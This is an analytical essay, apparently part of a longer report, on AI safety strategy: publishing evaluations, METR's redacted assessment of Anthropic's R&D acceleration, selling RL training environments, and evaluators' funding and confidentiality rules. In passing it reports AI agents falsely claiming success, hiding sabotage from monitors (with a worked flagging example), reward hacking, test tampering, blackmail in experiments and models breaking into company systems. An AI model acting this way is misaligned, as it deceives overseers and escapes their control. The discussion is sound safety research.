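Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped start the group now called METR, made a general argument for publication while the group was deciding how much to share. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Christiano, 2023) defends sharing test tasks, results and detailed accounts of what AI agents do well and badly. It even defends sharing small improvements in agent design where these are hard to separate from the results.

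Christiano argued that developers who underestimate their models will take too few precautions, and that even a careful developer may wrongly assume that a model can't tell a test from real use. He also argued that governments react mainly to what AI systems have been shown to do. He thought a realistic improvement in understanding could reduce the risk from AI by tens of per cent.

He acknowledged that the same information could speed up progress, because people who had underestimated AI might invest more and researchers might use a good account of a model's weaknesses to fix them. But he expected outsiders to learn the most from publication, because people who work with the models every day already have a feel for their abilities. The most enthusiastic developers were already running short of chips and trained staff, so more enthusiasm would make little difference. His "wild guess" was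 that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harms.

Part of this argument depends on timing. Suppose that publication brings AI progress forward by one day now. Some of that gain comes from easy improvements that somebody would otherwise have made later, so later progress is slower and the world gets back *c* days. If a later day is worth *r* times as much as a day now, because researchers and governments will do more with it, the net benefit in present days is

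*cr* − 1.

For work on AI agents, Christiano guessed that *c* was about 0.5, though he found anything from 0 to 0.9 reasonable. He thought a later day might be twice as valuable as an earlier one for technical safety work, which makes the net benefit zero if *c* is 0.5. He expected the value to rise even more for policy. If a later day is worth four times as much, the net benefit is one day if *c* is 0.5, but there is a net loss of 0.6 days if *c* is 0.1.

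These numbers probably support publication less now than they did in 2023. Christiano's estimate of *c* assumed that companies were investing very little in agents, which left many easy improvements for later. Companies now spend heavily on training agents, so the world would get fewer days back. The value of *r* has probably fallen too. If AI is already speeding up AI research, some of the valuable later days have arrived, and losing one of them does a lot of harm.

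Christiano also argued that better agents might make AI safer. He expected developers to build them from simple steps that people could understand, and thought they might become as useful as a human before serious reward hacking appeared. Critics correctly predicted that companies would instead train agents as a whole, with reinforcement learning in complicated environments. But Christiano treated his argument about safer agents as a separate one, and a reader can reject it and still favour sharing test results.

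A more damaging objection is that information reduces risk only if somebody acts on it. Some critics of evaluations doubt that anyone has a workable plan for responding if tests reveal dangerous capabilities, whereas investors can respond to evidence that AI works by putting in more money. If Christiano's guess of five to ten was otherwise right, publication would stop being worthwhile once the protective response was less than a fifth to a tenth as strong as he assumed. The time horizon has plainly changed how people talk about AI, but it is much harder to identify a precaution that a government or company took because of it.

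### What Anthropic redacted

Publishing what an evaluator learned inside a company raises a different problem from publishing a task. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Anthropic said the material was confidential and might help other companies develop AI faster.

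METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working there over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and took no payment. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

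The main public evidence is Anthropic's capabilities index, on which progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Two possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low and that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The second would mean that companies treat benchmarks as targets, some more than others.

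The redactions illustrate how a finding can be more useful to a rival than a task. A finding can reveal which method worked, how much computing power it needed, or what limits further progress. A rival that has only the task must still work out how to train a model to do it. The internal data METR saw included training compute for each area of work, reinforcement-learning metrics, and forecasts for a future model. A competitor with that kind of information could skip experiments that Anthropic had already run.

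Anthropic's choices also imply that it considered the headline figure fairly harmless. A rival that learns Anthropic is moving twice as fast may work harder, but it doesn't learn how to catch up. These choices are only weak evidence about the real danger, because Anthropic has a commercial interest in keeping its methods secret. The redactions would protect its lead whether or not they also slowed a dangerous race.

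Safety researchers who keep a set of tasks private can still leak useful information. A report that explains which training changes stopped a model from cheating could help a competitor even if it includes no test questions.

### What secrecy costs the public

Because of the redactions, outsiders can't properly check METR's conclusions. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed important evidence, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. But it also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anyone predicting whether the acceleration will continue would especially need that analysis.

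The conclusion spread much further than its caveats. On the day of publication, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized it as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Its summary line left out METR's range and the restriction to well-specified tasks. Readers could look up both, but not the evidence behind them.

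Secrecy also left well-informed people with estimates that were too low. The index showed an acceleration of about 1.7 before METR added Anthropic's recent internal models, and about 1.9 afterwards. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Greenblatt may have meant a slightly different quantity, but outsiders who plan around such forecasts could easily prepare too late.

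Some of what Anthropic withheld would have been little help to a rival. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

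The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, and a competitor can learn nothing from it about how to train a model. But it mattered to the public because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could have published "roughly two" in August without revealing any of its methods.

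Evidence about the methods is harder to share safely. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants legislators to see the full assessment. If Congress kept the material confidential, they could examine the bottleneck analysis and question METR about its interpretation without making the data public.

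## Whether safety researchers should build environments for AI companies

Anthropic withheld part of METR's findings because they might help other companies. Some safety researchers, by contrast, are considering building training environments and selling them to AI companies. An environment that teaches a model to admit its failures could make the model safer, but it could also end up as more training data for a stronger product.

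### The LessWrong exchange of November 2025

Ryan Kidd (2025), co-executive director of MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field gives too little status to people who start organizations. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, objected in the comments. If the field urged young people to start safety organizations, he expected them mostly to make "vaguely safety-adjacent RL environments" and sell them to big AI companies. He guessed, without confidence, that such environments make things worse, and he was fairly confident that they don't make things much better.

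Kidd answered that he knew of only two such companies with roots in AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organizations that promote safety. Habryka replied that selling environments had only just become very profitable, and he offered to bet that many more would appear within a year or two.

Another commenter thought that, for someone who understands the field deeply, building these environments is worse than most technical safety work but still does more good than harm. The main reason was that today's models often make innocent mistakes, such as writing insecure code or reporting success when they have failed, so nobody could tell if a model did either on purpose as part of a plan against its developers.

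Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose a company's coding agents finish 10,000 tasks. In 500 of them the agent falsely reports success out of sloppiness, and in 10 it does so to cover up sabotage. A monitor flags 90% of false reports of either kind, so it raises 459 flags, 9 of them for sabotage. Reviewers with time to read 60 flags will find about one case of sabotage. If training cuts the sloppy reports to 50 but doesn't reduce the sabotage, the monitor raises 54 flags, and the reviewers can read them all and find all 9 cases.

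Training might also teach the saboteur to hide better. In this example, that would cancel the benefit only if the share of sabotage the monitor catches fell from 90% to below about 12%. Removing the noise helps the reviewers even if the monitor gets much worse, because their time is the limiting factor.

The commenter was less sure of two further benefits. First, some of the training might also help against serious misalignment, at least before AI systems become vastly more intelligent than people. In Anthropic's later blackmail experiments, training on advice about ethical dilemmas had benefits that transferred widely, while the benefits of training on near-copies of the test did not. Second, a model that flatters researchers less might help alignment research more than capabilities research, because alignment results are harder to check, though the commenter called the direction of this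 effect unclear.

Habryka called building environments for AI companies high-variance. He could imagine environments that help, and was interested in ones for training monitors, but he expected most to make models "more helpful" and serve as generic training data, like the Wikipedia-navigation product described earlier. He and the defender were partly talking about different things. The defender meant environments that make models lie less, while Habryka was predicting which environments people would build once they had to sell them.

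### What companies would buy

An environment can do good or harm only if a company trains on it. Companies do spend money on environments. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. In *Don't build an RL environment startup*, andersonbcdefg thinks a researcher with free time might make a million dollars by selling an environment to a big AI company, though he himself wouldn't try to build a lasting business that way.

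It is harder to say whether a company would use a safety environment for safety, because sellers often don't know how customers use what they buy. One founder told Barber and Denain that it was hard to tell whether customers used environments for reinforcement learning or to generate solutions for other models to imitate. Companies behind the leaders tend to prefer imitation, because adding examples to a training set is easier than running reinforcement learning at a large scale.

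The structure of an environment also makes it easy to repurpose. In an environment for honest reporting of failed work, nearly all the safety content is in the grader, which compares the report with the log. The tasks and the sandbox are ordinary programming material, and they may have cost more to make. A buyer can turn it into a normal coding environment by replacing the grader with one that only checks whether the code works. The blackmail scenario is much less useful to such a buyer, because removing its grader leaves only a fictional office scenario.

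AI companies are choosier about which environments they buy when the computing needed to train on them is expensive. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) guesses that training on one hard programming task costs between $10 and $1,000 in computing. One reader thought this was 10 to 100 times too low. If the reader is right, a company has good reason to leave out any environment that doesn't visibly improve its model, even if the environment was cheap to buy.

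Companies do train on good behaviour when they see a reason to. Anthropic uses its own alignment environments. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes scenarios about traits such as admitting uncertainty instead of overstating a scientific conclusion, or staying open to correction during a long business task. It uses them to study whether reinforcing good traits improves alignment more broadly. So there is some demand for these environments, but the companies' own staff meet part of it.

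### What companies would have built anyway

Estimates of an environment's safety and capability gains both have to subtract the gains from what the company would have built anyway. Safety researchers sometimes say that companies would have got the capability gain anyway, but still count the whole safety gain as their own. For a single environment, this is right only if the company would have built a version with the capability gain but without the safety gain.

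Such cases exist, since companies have little reason to look for hacks that leave their scores intact. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* calls for auditing training environments for this reason. The defender in the LessWrong exchange similarly argued that companies will build environments on their own when doing so makes them look good. Outsiders should therefore expect to add more by working on problems that few customers notice.

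Christiano had used the counterfactual argument to defend his own best-known work, training models on human feedback. He argued that other techniques worked nearly as well, and that the more important the method became, the more certain it was that somebody would have developed it anyway. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* replies that markets become efficient only under heavy competition, when well-informed people put in the effort. Before ChatGPT, few researchers worked at the cutting edge and they faced little commercial pressure, so an obvious idea could have gone unused for years.

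That reply works well for 2020 but less well for 2026. Companies now compete hard for environments, and by spring Anthropic was producing them faster than it could check them. An outsider who gives Anthropic another thousand ordinary coding tasks probably adds very little, but one who can find the broken environments it already has might add a lot to both safety and capability.

### The older dispute over side effects

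Even if an environment advances capabilities, the gain may be small next to the safety gain. Safety researchers argued about how to weigh the two long before anyone sold environments. They call a general capability gain that is a side effect of safety work a *capability externality*. Soon after ChatGPT came out, Christiano debated the subject online with Dan Hendrycks (posting as Dan H), who directs the Center for AI Safety and later co-wrote *Safetywashing*.

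Hendrycks agreed that the goal is to improve safety relative to capability, but he didn't want researchers to make decisions by estimating that ratio. He argued that they are uncertain about the effects of their work, compete with one another, and face large rewards for making models more powerful, so motivated reasoning will bias their estimates. He proposed a simpler rule, that safety researchers should aim for work with minimal, measurable effects on general capability. He gave InstructGPT, a project by an OpenAI alignment team, as a warning. In his view, it made ChatGPT arrive far earlier, and ChatGPT pushed Google into the AI race and drew in billions of dollars.

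Christiano thought this rule would make researchers give up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays. He proposed judging a project by

safety progress − X × acceleration,

where X is the harm done by one unit of acceleration, measured in units of safety progress. He compared a project that yields 10 units of safety and 1 of capability with one that takes the same labour and yields 1 unit of safety and none of capability. By the formula the first is worth 10 − X and the second is worth 1, so the first is better as long as X is below 9. A strict rule against side effects would always choose the second.

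They also disagreed about what counts as a capability. Christiano pointed out that companies hesitate to deploy systems that confidently state falsehoods, so research on honesty makes AI more valuable. Hendrycks used "capability" to mean general skills such as reasoning, planning and prediction, not commercial value. He split truthfulness into accuracy, which is a capability, and calibration and honesty, which are safety goals. By this distinction, a grader that gives points only for correct answers, like the one for Wikipedia navigation, trains accuracy and not honesty.

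Hendrycks added that the classification can change. If research on resisting adversarial attacks became the best way to improve ordinary accuracy, capabilities researchers would take it up in large numbers, and safety researchers should work on something else. By that standard, safety researchers should probably leave work on simple test-tampering to the companies, because environment buyers already treat reward hacking as their top concern.

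Christiano also estimated that if a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about side effects, they would speed up overall AI progress by less than 1%. He reasoned that even adding 10% more capabilities researchers would speed it up by only about 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and computing power matters more than ideas. Safety researchers should have a smaller effect because they aren't trying to speed up progress. A 1% speed-up would make something five years away arrive about 18 days sooner.

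Christiano called this a rough estimate made before the facts were known, and it applies less well to environment builders than to most safety researchers. The estimate is an average that includes people whose work rarely involves a company's training, such as those who study the inner workings of small models. A firm that sells training environments supplies a direct input to capability, so its effect per person could be several times higher.

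Some people also think a small acceleration is worse than it sounds. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* argues that the bottleneck in alignment is work that has to happen in sequence, because each step builds on the last. Hiring more people doesn't shorten it, so lost calendar time is hard to make up. On this view X is large. The commenter is fairly unconcerned about theoretical alignment research that might accidentally advance capabilities, but much more critical of people who do capabilities work at AI companies and justify it by saying that they also help with alignment.

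### A rough estimate for environments

Christiano complained that he never saw reasonable calculations behind the worry about externalities. Here is a simple one for environments, with invented figures. Multiply three things: the share of all environments that safety groups supply, the capability gain from one of theirs compared with an ordinary environment, and the part of that gain that companies would not have obtained some other way. With values of 2%, 0.3 and 0.5,

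2% × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.3%.

Safety groups would then add 0.3% to the capability gains that companies get from environments. If environments account for a third of all AI progress, the overall speed-up is 0.1%, or about nine hours a year.

The formula multiplies the three assumptions together, so doubling any one of them doubles the answer. The assumption with the widest plausible range therefore matters most. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

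| Assumption | Low | Central | High | Range of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of supply | 0.2% | 2% | 10% | 0.03% to 1.5% |
| Capability gain per environment | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.1% to 1% |
| Part not displaced | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.12% to 0.54% |

The answer depends most on what share of environments safety-minded sellers supply, and Kidd and Habryka disagreed about something close to that. If one company spends $1 billion a year on environments, 2% is $20 million, which would buy 10,000 tasks at $2,000 each. Two start-ups could supply that many. A 10% share would take a whole industry of safety-minded sellers, which is roughly what Habryka was willing to bet on.

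The formula doesn't count the effect of methods for improving environments. Suppose a safety group publishes a method for repairing graders, and it makes a fifth of all environments 5% more useful. That would add 1% before displacement and 0.5% after it, which is more than the central estimate for all the environments that safety groups sell.

To compare the speed-up with a safety benefit, suppose that delaying AI by a year would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points. A speed-up of 0.1% of a year would then raise that chance by 0.002 percentage points, or one in 50,000. Someone who accepts the argument about sequential work might value delay ten times as highly, which would make the increase one in 5,000. The environments lower the risk overall if their safety benefit is larger than this increase, and it seems quite possible that the benefit of good ones is.

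The greater harm may be to the safety field itself. *AI safety needs startups* (2026) cites an estimate that the world spends about 250 times as much on AI capabilities as on AI safety. If a tenth of the safety money went to generic training data instead, capabilities spending would grow by 0.04% and safety spending would shrink by 10%. If Habryka's prediction came true, the safety field would therefore suffer even if the environments did not speed up capabilities.

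*AI safety needs startups* instead concludes from the ratio that avoiding projects that might backfire is less of a priority when safety is so badly outspent. The post discusses Anthropic, which started as a safety company and now speeds up frontier AI development, but doesn't find enough such cases to call them a pattern.

### Whether better environments are already part of the trend

In the estimate, each extra environment adds slightly to progress. Redwood Research argues in a post that companies had been improving their environments all along, and that this was already one of the causes of AI's existing rate of improvement. It therefore disputes the related belief, held by some people in 2025, that companies had been training on very poor environments and that capabilities would jump above the trend once they obtained good ones.

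According to the post, long-running trends in AI consist of many hard-won advances that each feel like a breakthrough to the people involved. A company that puts more effort into environments takes it from other work that was probably almost as useful. The post still predicts that environments will matter a great deal. A company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year could reasonably spend 5% of that on them, and $1 billion would buy a million environments at $1,000 each.

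This argument supports a lower figure for the part not displaced. If a company can easily move money and staff between environments and other work, losing a supplier sets it back only by the difference between environments and its next-best option. Cutting the figure from 0.5 to 0.2 would reduce the estimate from 0.3% to 0.12%. But an extra environment can still have an effect even if progress stays on trend. Redwood Research accepts that progress would have slowed without such advances, so everyone who contributes one helps keep it on trend.

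METR has since found an acceleration at Anthropic that looks like a break from the trend Redwood Research expected to continue. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, so it isn't evidence that better environments caused it, though the AI's work may include building environments. The post had predicted that models would help people make environments well before they could make good ones alone. As models take over more of this work, an outside supplier adds less.

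### Whether better behaviour hides warning signs

The defender of environments thought their main drawback was that they might make AI companies look more competent and less reckless than they are. A model that stops lying about small things causes fewer embarrassing incidents, so the public and governments may see less reason to act. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* similarly argues that describing Anthropic and OpenAI as organizations that work on safety makes them look more careful than they have been.

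The defender's first reply was that withholding easy improvements to make companies look bad is a poor strategy for anyone who thinks ordinary safety methods have a good chance of working. The defender put that chance above 50%, counting the methods as working if they lead to AI systems that are more competent than people and aligned enough to take over the safety research. Someone who put the chance at 5% would judge the strategy differently, because the improvements would then mostly give false comfort.

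The other reply was that there would be fewer warnings, but each would be more informative. If a model with little safety training does something alarming, the company can promise to use more safety environments next time and cite research suggesting they would have prevented the incident. It can't use that excuse if the model has already had all the standard safety training. Researchers can also train a copy without the safety environments and publish what it does, so the evidence isn't lost.

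But only the company can run that comparison on its strongest model, and it may not want to publish the result. Outsiders can run it on open models, but the results may differ a good deal, as attempts to reproduce Anthropic's work on emergent misalignment showed.

The objection has become stronger since the exchange. In summer 2026, models broke into real companies' systems, and Anthropic and OpenAI then paused some of their training. Visible misbehaviour changed what the two AI companies did within weeks, which few published arguments have done. If better environments had removed the minor symptoms but left the underlying problem, the two companies might have discovered it later, when their models were stronger.

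How serious this is depends on the environment. Training on near-copies of the blackmail test removed a warning sign with almost no benefit. A safety group that wants to avoid hiding problems has good reason to sell material more like the advice on ethical dilemmas, and to keep its own tests, which the company never trains on.

### Hobbhahn's case for safety products

Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the testing company Apollo Research, thinks some safety work belongs in a business. In *The case for AGI safety products*, Hobbhahn argues for products that make money and also make artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that could do most of what people do, safer. According to the longer version, such products are good "if and only if" their incentives line up with safety. Otherwise, the company gets "pulled sideways" and gives up progress on safety for short-term profit.

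Hobbhahn's argument that the incentives line up depends on solutions carrying over in two ways. First, solutions for today's models must carry over to much stronger ones. He expects this because he thinks AI that can automate AI research will be a scaled-up version of current systems. He admits that this should not persuade anyone who believes safety requires a theoretical breakthrough. Second, solutions to one problem must carry over to others. Companies will pay to stop an AI agent from leaking their private data, but few customers today would pay to find out whether an AI company's internal model is scheming. A well-calibrated monitor built to catch leaks might be adapted to catch scheming.

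Commercial work could fund safety research at a larger scale. Hobbhahn expected that by 2026 or 2027 a safety organization could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety work, and investors may provide that money faster than charities. He also compares AI safety with computer security, whose market is about 5 to 10% of the size of the IT market. Customers who run real agents would also give researchers evidence about failures that is otherwise unavailable.

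He considers monitoring the most promising product, though he notes that nobody has yet verified this in practice. He also lists evaluation tools, interpretability, red-teaming and computer security as suitable fields. He does not list training environments, and they fit his conditions less well. Customers buy environments to improve their models and will be satisfied even if the improvement has nothing to do with safety, whereas a monitor that serves its customers better also improves safety, because they want it to catch bad behaviour.

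A commenter on *The case for AGI safety products*, who was also thinking of building monitors, proposed asking whether the capabilities team of a company that cares about safety only as much as it must to make money could have built the same product. If so, "safety monitor" may just be another name for a tool that makes AI reliable enough to sell.

According to the reply, good monitors would probably make AI products more effective, but they were quite unlikely to push the frontier, since hundreds of people at AI companies already work on that full time, and letting ordinary programmers work faster would do little harm. The reader objected that better products make the underlying models more profitable, which sustains investment, and that those hundreds of employees aren't all building monitors. The second objection is fair, because the counterfactual effect depends on how many people are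 working on the same problem, and for a neglected problem that may be almost nobody.

Another reader saw the same commercial effect as an advantage, because companies will pay for more alignment work if it makes AI more valuable. Both readers may be right, in which case the dispute again depends on Christiano's X.

By this test, a safety researcher who builds an environment that a capabilities team would soon have built anyway does little harm and little good. An environment that no capabilities team would ever build may do a lot of good, but it will be hard to sell. A safety business therefore has to find something that companies will pay for but wouldn't make themselves. Outside audits are one candidate, since a company can't audit itself independently.

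Staying in that gap takes discipline. One commenter on *The case for AGI safety products* noted that successful start-ups usually change direction at least once, and argued that founders should follow the demand and return to safety later with more money and staff. This may be sound business advice, but it also fairly describes how a safety start-up becomes the kind of seller that Habryka predicted. In *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?*, the founder of a company that automates safety research raised this concern, asking whether some products, such as environments for end-to-end reinforcement learning, are likely to do net harm whatever the intention.

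### BlueDot's case for giving companies targets

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, wants people to build environments that deliberately make models more capable at useful things. BlueDot's *Give AI companies something to aim* says that when companies release a model, about half of the evaluations they report measure general capabilities and the other half measure dangerous ones. Hardly any measure whether the model can help with safety research, defend a computer network, speed up vaccine development or detect coordinated disinformation. If companies had scores for these abilities, they might compete on them, and they could turn the evaluations into environments for training models.

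This approach deliberately relies on an effect that critics of METR's time horizon worry about, which is that published measures influence what AI companies work on. If they do, a safety group can try to steer companies in a better direction. But the evidence on the time horizon suggests that they mostly don't. In that case, a free benchmark for vaccine research won't change much either, and the environments would have to be useful enough for companies to buy them anyway.

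BlueDot suggests two ways to find tasks. A designer can have a model try to reproduce a finished safety project and note where it gets stuck. The designer can also ask safety researchers to spend a couple of weeks logging every time an AI tool fails them, then build tasks from the failures that recur.

It also warns against general capabilities "dressed up in safety language". Programming in Python is a general skill, whereas getting better at TransformerLens, a software library for studying the internals of language models, removes an obstacle to one kind of safety research.

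The distinction is sensible, but BlueDot doesn't quite keep to it. Its sample complaints from researchers include that a model invents citations and that it needs ten exchanges to understand how a codebase is organized. Any capabilities team would want to fix both. Only a third example, that a model can't trace activations correctly through a network, is specific to interpretability. If real safety researchers' logs look like this, most of their complaints will be about general weaknesses, and an environment built from them will mostly train general skill.

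Even the TransformerLens tasks need checking, because a model that gets better at studying neural networks may also get better at designing them. If an environment is specific to safety, a model trained in it should do much better on interpretability problems than a model given a matched amount of ordinary programming practice, but little or no better on general machine-learning engineering.

BlueDot thinks two people working full time could make a first batch in a month. The company might pay for about 100 problems, check them, and ask for more if they are good. At the prices that Barber and Denain report for most tasks, 100 problems would bring in between $20,000 and $200,000. The company will probably choose which kinds of problems to reorder by how much they improved its model. If the citation tasks raise the model's scores and the activation tasks don't, it will order more citation tasks.

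## What evaluation developers restrict, refuse and disclose

A safety group that doesn't want its tests to become training data can ask companies not to train on them, keep some results private, turn down certain funding or customers, or refuse some kinds of work. Most of the rules evaluation developers have published protect the accuracy of their tests and their own independence, and few directly address whether the work makes models more capable.

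### METR's request about training

METR's *RE-Bench* (2024) is a set of seven tasks for comparing AI agents with human experts at AI research. In one, the agent has to speed up a script that trains a language model. The official solution cuts the running time from 272 seconds to 94. In another, the agent uses reinforcement learning (RL) to turn GPT-2, a small, old model, into a chatbot. Each task is scored automatically, so with little change it could serve as an RL environment for training models to do AI research.

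METR released the tasks under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell them. In the instructions that accompany the code, it informally asks users to take "reasonable steps" to keep the tasks out of training data. It asks them not to publish unprotected solutions, not to send the material to services that may train on it, and not to use it "to train or otherwise improve the abilities of frontier models". METR makes an exception for people who are building or running dangerous-capability evaluations to decide what safety limits a model needs.

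Nobody enforces METR's request not to train on its tasks. A company that trained on them would not break the licence, and METR would probably never find out. The request still has some value because a researcher at a well-meaning company may otherwise assume that an open licence means METR doesn't mind.

METR also put some solutions in password-protected files. The password is in the public instructions, so this stops programs that collect text from the web but not a person who wants the files. The password protects only against training by imitation, since reinforcement learning doesn't need the solutions.

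Suppose the coding task with editable tests came with the same terms. A company that wanted to follow them would have to decide whether training a model not to tamper with tests counts as improving its abilities. It probably doesn't when the problems are unsolvable, but on solvable problems the same training also rewards good programming. The broader request to keep the tasks out of training data would rule out training on either kind. That request applies only to METR's own material, though, so the company could write similar tasks itself, much as Anthropic wrote thousands of near-copies of its blackmail test.

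The exception also seems to allow some training. An evaluator may need to fine-tune a model on a few tasks to find out what it can do at its best. The fine-tuned copy is more capable, at least on those tasks, and the only safeguard against its use in a product is the company's own restraint.

### Private tasks and private findings

An evaluator depends less on goodwill if it keeps its tasks private, as METR does with many of its own. But an unreleased model normally runs on its developer's computers, so the developer could record every task an evaluator sends. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it has offered evaluators "zero-data retention where needed", meaning it does not store what they send or what the model answers. That protects a private task much better than a request does, although the company still has to carry it out. An evaluator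 who runs an open model on its own machines avoids the problem.

Outsiders may also try to obtain private material. METR's *Updates* reports two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

METR's secrecy rules mostly concern what it learns from AI companies. *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed". Only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Staff are not supposed to tell colleagues which company they are working with. These rules make it harder for one AI company to learn another's methods through METR, but they don't limit what a company does with METR's findings about its own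 model.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes a policy of *differential publishing*, which means choosing how openly to share each result by weighing the benefits against the risks. Every new project starts at the most restrictive level, and anyone who wants to share more has to make the case for it. Apollo also removes sensitive details from what it publishes. Because Apollo applies the policy itself, outsiders can't check how often it approves wider sharing.

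For the editable-tests task, this could mean sharing different parts with different people. Apollo might publish how often each model cheats. The public would learn a lot from those rates, and a company would get little to train on. Apollo might also show the model's developer some examples of cheating without sharing the folders.

It would be harder to decide whether to publish a reliable method for finding loopholes. Publishing it would help every developer keep cheating out of its training, including developers that would otherwise deploy models with bad habits. It would also improve capability training at all of them. The rough estimate for environments suggested that a general method can matter more than the environments that safety groups supply. Apollo's published norms leave such a case to judgement, but the default is to keep results private, so the method would stay private if the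 arguments were evenly balanced.

### What OpenAI's contracts allow

A company's contract can also restrict publication. In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with the outside groups that test its models before release. Testers either keep the right to use their own work or receive that right back from OpenAI under a licence, which implies that OpenAI owns the work in at least some cases. They may use the work for research, publication and teaching, but not commercially, and they need OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything.

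The definition of confidential information covers the outputs of unreleased models and anything the tester created with those models. One excerpt lifts the duty of secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts noncommercial research on versions of OpenAI's technology that are already public.

All these conditions bind the tester, and the excerpts put no limit on what OpenAI may do with the work. If an evaluator ran the editable-tests task on an unreleased model and handed over everything it made under the agreement, OpenAI would have the folders, the grader and a collection of scored attempts. OpenAI could then use the folders for reinforcement learning or train another model to imitate the honest solutions. The full agreements may contain a clause that forbids these uses, and an evaluator who handed over only a written report would give OpenAI much less.

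The ban on commercial use stops the tester from selling the same material to OpenAI's rivals, so any capability gain from the environment stays with one company. A safety group that worries about a race between AI companies might prefer that to open publication. It might also want a clause that forbids OpenAI from training on its tests or close imitations of them. OpenAI could enforce the commercial-use ban in court, but the tester would have trouble enforcing the training ban because it can't see what OpenAI trains on.

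### Who pays the evaluator

METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations from frontier-company employees or at their direction. It also takes no compensation for its risk assessments and model evaluations, as its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* confirms. Donors pay for nearly all its work, and in August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months. Companies do let it run their models without charge, and it uses these "significant free tokens", as it calls them, for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

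AVERI, a group that audits AI companies, has a similar rule. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the group refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives and took no compensation for an audit of Google DeepMind.

Apollo Research generally asks companies to pay a fair market price for evaluations, because it wants evaluation to become like other established industries, where customers pay for the work. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, as well as grants and investments from organizations it evaluates. It also removes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company.

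OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment, in cash or as free use of its models, and some decline. It too promises that payment never depends on the results. But such a promise can't cover future contracts, so an evaluator that expects to be hired again still has some reason to avoid upsetting its customer.

METR's rule removes that worry about fees, but free access to models raises a similar one because it is also worth money. METR doesn't say how much its access is worth.

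These payment rules address bias and have little effect on capabilities. A company could train on the folders with editable tests equally well whether METR gave it the folders for free or Apollo sold them to it. Payment matters more when a company buys training material, because it will order more of whatever improved its model and so influence what the seller builds next. A company that pays for a finding about cheating has less influence on what the evaluator builds next.

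### Apollo's change to a for-profit company

In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally required to consider a stated public purpose. It expected demand for its research and evaluations to outgrow what a nonprofit could supply. It also raised money from investors and set up a separate product team, which began with tools for monitoring coding agents. These changes follow much of Hobbhahn's case for safety products.

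To protect its mission, Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors". The board had three seats at the time. Mission directors must be independent of the company and its funders, and they may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his AI forecasts.

One mission director on a board of three can't win a vote alone, and two on a board of six would still be a minority. Apollo didn't mention a veto in its announcement. A mission director can object or resign publicly, which may be embarrassing enough to change a decision, but the other directors have to agree before the company turns down a profitable contract. Apollo said it was still working on further safeguards.

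The product also creates a possible conflict of interest. Apollo plans to keep evaluating frontier AI companies while offering its monitoring tools first to companies at the frontier of building or using agents, so the same company could be both a subject of its evaluations and a customer. Apollo's earlier norms include a rule against outside grants and investments, but they don't cover product sales.

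### FrontierMath and an unwritten promise

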